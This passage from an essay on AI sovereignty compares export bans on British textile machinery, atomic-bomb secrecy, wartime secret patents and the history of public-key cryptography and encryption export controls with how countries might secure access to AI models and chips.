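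How much lag a country can tolerate depends on what it uses AI for. A system for translating official documents could remain useful for years, but a model 12 months behind an attacker's might be nearly useless for defence against hackers. Open-weight models already lag further on long, difficult attacks than on short tasks. A government might reasonably run its public services on downloaded weights and still want a foreign AI service for cybersecurity.

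A country can use closed services and open weights as backups for each other. If the United States cut off a closed service, the country could switch to open weights and stay about four months behind, as long as new weights kept coming. If China stopped publishing weights, the country could pay for an American service. It would be in serious trouble only if both happened at once, which the events of 2026 make easier to imagine. American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Muse Glimmer would help, but those companies can also stop publishing.

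Dong-A Ilbo recommends that South Korea diversify in this way and have domestic models for defence and government. It also suggests that the country make itself indispensable. The Netherlands has a say in chip export negotiations because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. A British minister made a similar argument to the House of Lords after the suspension. South Korea already makes much of the world's advanced memory for AI chips, so this strategy is more realistic there than in most countries.

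States with nothing indispensable to offer have fewer choices. They gain the most when great powers compete for their developers by giving models away, but they cannot make either power continue. Some could share the cost of a model and publish the weights, so that no single government could withhold it from the others. They would still need to buy chips, mostly American ones, and pay for each new version.

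## Technologies that states kept secret: textile machinery, the atomic bomb and cryptography

States tried to keep important technologies from their rivals long before anyone restricted AI chips or model weights. Britain banned exports of textile machines, the United States guarded the secrets of the atomic bomb, and a British intelligence agency hid a new kind of encryption. Rivals eventually caught up in every case. How long they took depended partly on whether they lacked knowledge, which is all that secrecy can withhold, or materials and factories.

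### Textile machinery

In the late eighteenth century British inventors mechanised cotton spinning, and Parliament tried to stop other countries from copying their machines. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, the historian David Jeremy (1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. An Irish law of 1785 set a fine of £500 and a year in prison for anyone who persuaded textile workers to emigrate. Parliament largely stopped trying to prevent workers from emigrating in 1824, but controlled machine exports until 1843.

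Some textile machines reached America much faster than others. In 1770 James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once. By 1775 Philadelphia had a jenny with several improvements on his design. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, which spun continuously, but Americans had no successful mill using his system until 1790.

A competent carpenter could build a jenny, but the water frame was harder to copy. In 1790 William Pollard of Philadelphia applied for an American patent on a version of it. Jeremy notes that Pollard's machine apparently had only two pairs of rollers to draw out the fibres, while Arkwright's had four, and that this would have seriously limited what Pollard's could do.

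Samuel Slater did better in Rhode Island the same year. He had served an apprenticeship in Derbyshire with one of Arkwright's partners, so he knew how to build and adjust the machines and run a mill. He decided to emigrate after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a premium to a builder of textile machines. He reconstructed Arkwright's system largely from memory.

A machine was of little use without a mechanic like Slater who understood it. In 1783 a spinning mule reached Philadelphia from England. Joseph Hague had built the city's first known jenny, but he could not put together the more complicated mule. Jeremy concludes that a country needed an informed mechanic to adopt a new system, but once it had working mills, it could pick up later improvements from drawings or sample machines.

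Britain therefore had to keep its workers at home, but it couldn't. French agents visited English workshops, probably at mealtimes or closing time, and offered workers high wages. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of Anglo-French rivalry, describes how France kept recruiting key workers despite a British law of 1719. When a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his tools, customs officers asked whether he had sworn a false oath to leave England, and he answered with a line of poetry to the effect that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it.

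*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), a study of Board of Trade records, finds that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. After 1824, for instance, an engineer could legally move to France and build a machine there that his former employer could not freely export. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, an online summary of the article, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, many British industrialists opposed the bans because they lost customers and expected the bans to make other countries try harder to develop their own machines.

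The bans explain only part of the 21-year gap between Arkwright's patent and Slater's mill. The American War of Independence took up eight of those years, and Jeremy also attributes the timing to market conditions and technical difficulties. Britain lost its secrets but remained the world's largest cotton manufacturer long after 1843, with experienced workers, machine makers and merchants that a newcomer could not quickly match.

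### What the United States published about the bomb

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted a little over four years, from the first test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Yet a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army publicly released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had built the bomb.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, allowed the report to include which methods of producing bomb material had worked and roughly how, because he thought foreigners could learn that much from newspapers. He withheld the details. Critics replied that the outline was the valuable part, because other countries could learn from it which methods to pursue and would work out the details as they went.

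Soviet translators studied the report closely. The first edition mentioned that an unexpected effect had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, where the project made plutonium. The next American edition dropped that sentence, but the Russian translation, which mostly follows the later edition, includes it. Anyone who compared the two American editions could see which information the Americans regretted publishing.

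Congress then had to decide how much to keep secret in peacetime. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, describes how Senator Brien McMahon proposed a fairly open system under civilian control. In February 1946 Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press, which badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act that President Truman signed in August kept civilian control but created a category of "restricted data", with penalties up to death for betraying it.

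The Act also ended most of the wartime cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the bomb. This gave Britain another reason to start its own programme, and it tested a bomb in 1952.

### The failed plan to control uranium

American officials also considered an alternative to secrecy. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed that a United Nations authority should control the world's uranium and inspect every plant that used a significant amount of it. Countries could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes but not make weapons. Wellerstein stresses that this plan relied on physically controlling materials instead of keeping knowledge secret.

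Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations in June. The United States would keep its few bombs until the Soviet Union had shown that it was not building any, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that the United States disarm first and that each state then police itself. By September Baruch saw no prospect of agreement.

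Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Inspection would also have required Soviet society to become much more open, which Stalin would not accept. His secrecy therefore made it harder to reach an agreement that might have ended the American monopoly without an arms race.

### Spies, uranium and factories

Klaus Fuchs and other Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had already given Moscow a reasonably complete explanation of implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core. Groves's security staff listened to telephone calls and read letters, but according to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015), they caught none of the spies there.

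Wellerstein thinks it is hard to estimate how much time this stolen information saved, because the Soviets did not fully trust it and repeated the work. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues about the spying. The historian David Holloway, quoted by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), says that Kurchatov instead suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars. Soviet physicists then did the work themselves.

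He also points out that most of the effort in building a bomb goes into producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. The dates of the main steps fit this:

| | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor starts | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 | 4 years and 3 weeks |
| First bomb test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 4 years and 6 weeks |
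| Time from reactor to bomb | About 2 years 7 months | About 2 years 8 months | |

The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States both when it started its first reactor and when it tested a bomb. Although it had a good description of the American design throughout, it got from reactor to bomb no faster than the Americans had. The comparison is rough, since the Soviet economy was in ruins and the work might have taken much longer without the stolen information.

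A shortage of uranium held the Soviets back before 1945. According to the New York Review of Books, a graphite reactor like the American one needed much more uranium than they could get, and the alternative design needed heavy water, which they also lacked. They had also not yet made the bomb a priority.

The historian Michael Gordin reports in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that after the war an organisation Groves directed controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He says this significantly slowed the Soviet project. But uranium turned out to be fairly common once governments had a reason to look for it. Stalin sent prospectors across Central Asia, took factories from the countries his army occupied, and put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population.

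Scientists who opposed strict secrecy argued that Hiroshima had already revealed the most important secret, that a bomb could work. Groves's side answered that even temporary secrecy was useful if it delayed other countries and made the bomb more expensive for them. On the evidence, secrecy probably caused some delay, but shortages of uranium and industrial plant caused more.

The United States also misjudged how long its atomic monopoly would last. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in complete secrecy. Physicists with less access to secret information guessed five or six. As late as September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Gordin blames secrecy for part of this failure, because it kept agencies from combining what each of them knew. Knowing about the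 uranium monopoly also made Groves too confident.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

The United States also kept thousands of more ordinary inventions secret during the war. From July 1940, the Patent Office could forbid an inventor to disclose an invention and delay the patent for as long as necessary. It issued about 11,200 such orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines what happened to the inventions and the firms that made them.

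Officials cancelled almost all the remaining secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from early 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others from the same year and field, then used this variation to check whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret.

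Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a citation from a later patent than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from inventions that followed within three or four years, after which it faded. Secrecy seems to have delayed later work rather than permanently suppressing ideas. Gross found no such effect for government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

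Secrecy orders also affected small firms more than large ones. Gross compared firms' patenting before and after the war according to the share of their wartime applications that the government had made secret. His estimates imply that if the share in a given field rose from zero to 100 per cent, these firms' chance of patenting in that field in 1946–50 changed as follows:

| Firms | Change in chance of patenting |
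|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 percentage points |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −22 percentage points (not clearly different from zero) |

Small firms may have had no other line of research to turn to. Some might have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks this is less likely, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly. The result is nearly the opposite of the Bell decree's effect, where small and young firms gained the most when patents became free to use.

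The programme did keep inventions out of public view. Gross traced technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents, and found that their use in books and other patents jumped only after the secrecy orders ended. The 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont included almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, but about a tenth of those from ordinary ones. These findings show that secrecy kept the inventions from the public and from customers, but not whether it kept them from foreign spies, who had other sources.

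Gross could not determine how the secrecy orders affected invention as a whole. The fields with the most orders grew quickly before and after the war, so any overall damage may have been small.

### GCHQ and public-key cryptography

Cryptography was one of the fields with the most secrecy orders. They covered 45 per cent of the wartime cryptography applications that eventually became patents, and two others remained secret until 2000. But unlike an atomic bomb, a new method of encryption needs no uranium and hardly any equipment, so its discoverer can lose a monopoly as soon as someone else has the same idea.

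Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued that the recipient could instead publish a key that anyone could use to encrypt a message, and keep secret a different key for decrypting it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do this in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a related method for agreeing on a key in 1974.

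Cocks's method relies on the fact that it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to recover them from the result. A tiny example uses the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The public key is 33 together with the number 3, and the private key is 7. To send the number 4, the sender calculates

4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33

and sends 31. The recipient calculates

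31⁷, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33

and has the message. The private key works because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone can break this example by factoring 33, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

GCHQ kept all this secret, but outsiders soon discovered it independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea in 1976, along with a method like Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a method equivalent to Cocks's in 1977, which became known as RSA. GCHQ had been about six years ahead on the idea and four on Cocks's method, but it didn't announce its discoveries until December 1997.

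The agency gained little from its head start, partly because the computers of the 1970s were too slow to run the methods conveniently. Its secrecy also left the commercial opportunity to the American inventors of RSA, who patented the algorithm and founded a company to sell it.

### The failure of export controls on encryption

The US government tried to restrain the new research. In 1978 it used the peacetime version of the patent secrecy law to order George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to keep secret an encryption device he had designed. After protests, it withdrew the order within months.

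It also treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In the 1990s they could easily get permission for mass-market software only if its keys were short, usually 40 bits. Such a key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one by trial and error in about eight days, using computers that would otherwise have been idle. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, far too many to try.

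Anyone could copy strong encryption software once it existed. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, and it quickly spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. Because US export rules did not cover printed books, PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and people in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. The government lifted most of the export restrictions in January 2000.

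The controls still affected people who never tried to evade them. American companies sold weakened software to foreign customers for years, so ordinary customers often had to use weak encryption, even though a foreign government or a determined criminal could get strong encryption throughout the 1990s. Many websites supported the short keys long after they needed to, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using them.

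### AI's weights, methods and factories

Different parts of AI resemble different cases. People can carry AI methods in memory, as Slater carried his knowledge of textile machinery, and an engineer who changes employers may be more useful to a rival than a document. Others can also discover the methods independently, as happened with public-key cryptography.

Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, and nobody can recall either once it is public. But PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while the largest open-weight models need dozens of expensive chips. A good encryption program also stays useful for many years, whereas an excellent model may soon fall far behind its competitors.

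Training a frontier model requires scarce industrial resources, as building the bomb did. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a discussion of a history of the hydrogen bomb, also compares the bomb to AI, noting that secrets leaked from the leading laboratories and that computing was a major bottleneck. But the leading state has less control over the necessary resources in AI. Groves's organisation controlled nearly all known uranium, while private companies own most AI chips and sell or rent them to customers abroad unless a government stops them.

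Copying the leader can save AI developers time and compute. By contrast, Gordin points out that no country has built an atomic bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, even though every later country knew that a bomb was possible.

The most important difference between AI and the atomic bomb is that a thief can take the finished AI model. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, but he could not send it any plutonium, so it still had to build the reactors. Someone who steals a model's weights does not have to repeat the training done in the leader's data centres. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) argue in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that protecting weights from foreign adversaries would take a level of security never seen before.

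The ease of copying also helps a leader that keeps its weights secret. In 1946 the United States had only a handful of bombs, and each new one required more uranium or plutonium. An AI developer can put a new model on every suitable chip it controls within days. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by only four months, compared with the four years that the atomic monopoly lasted, but the leader could start using its advantage at full scale almost immediately.
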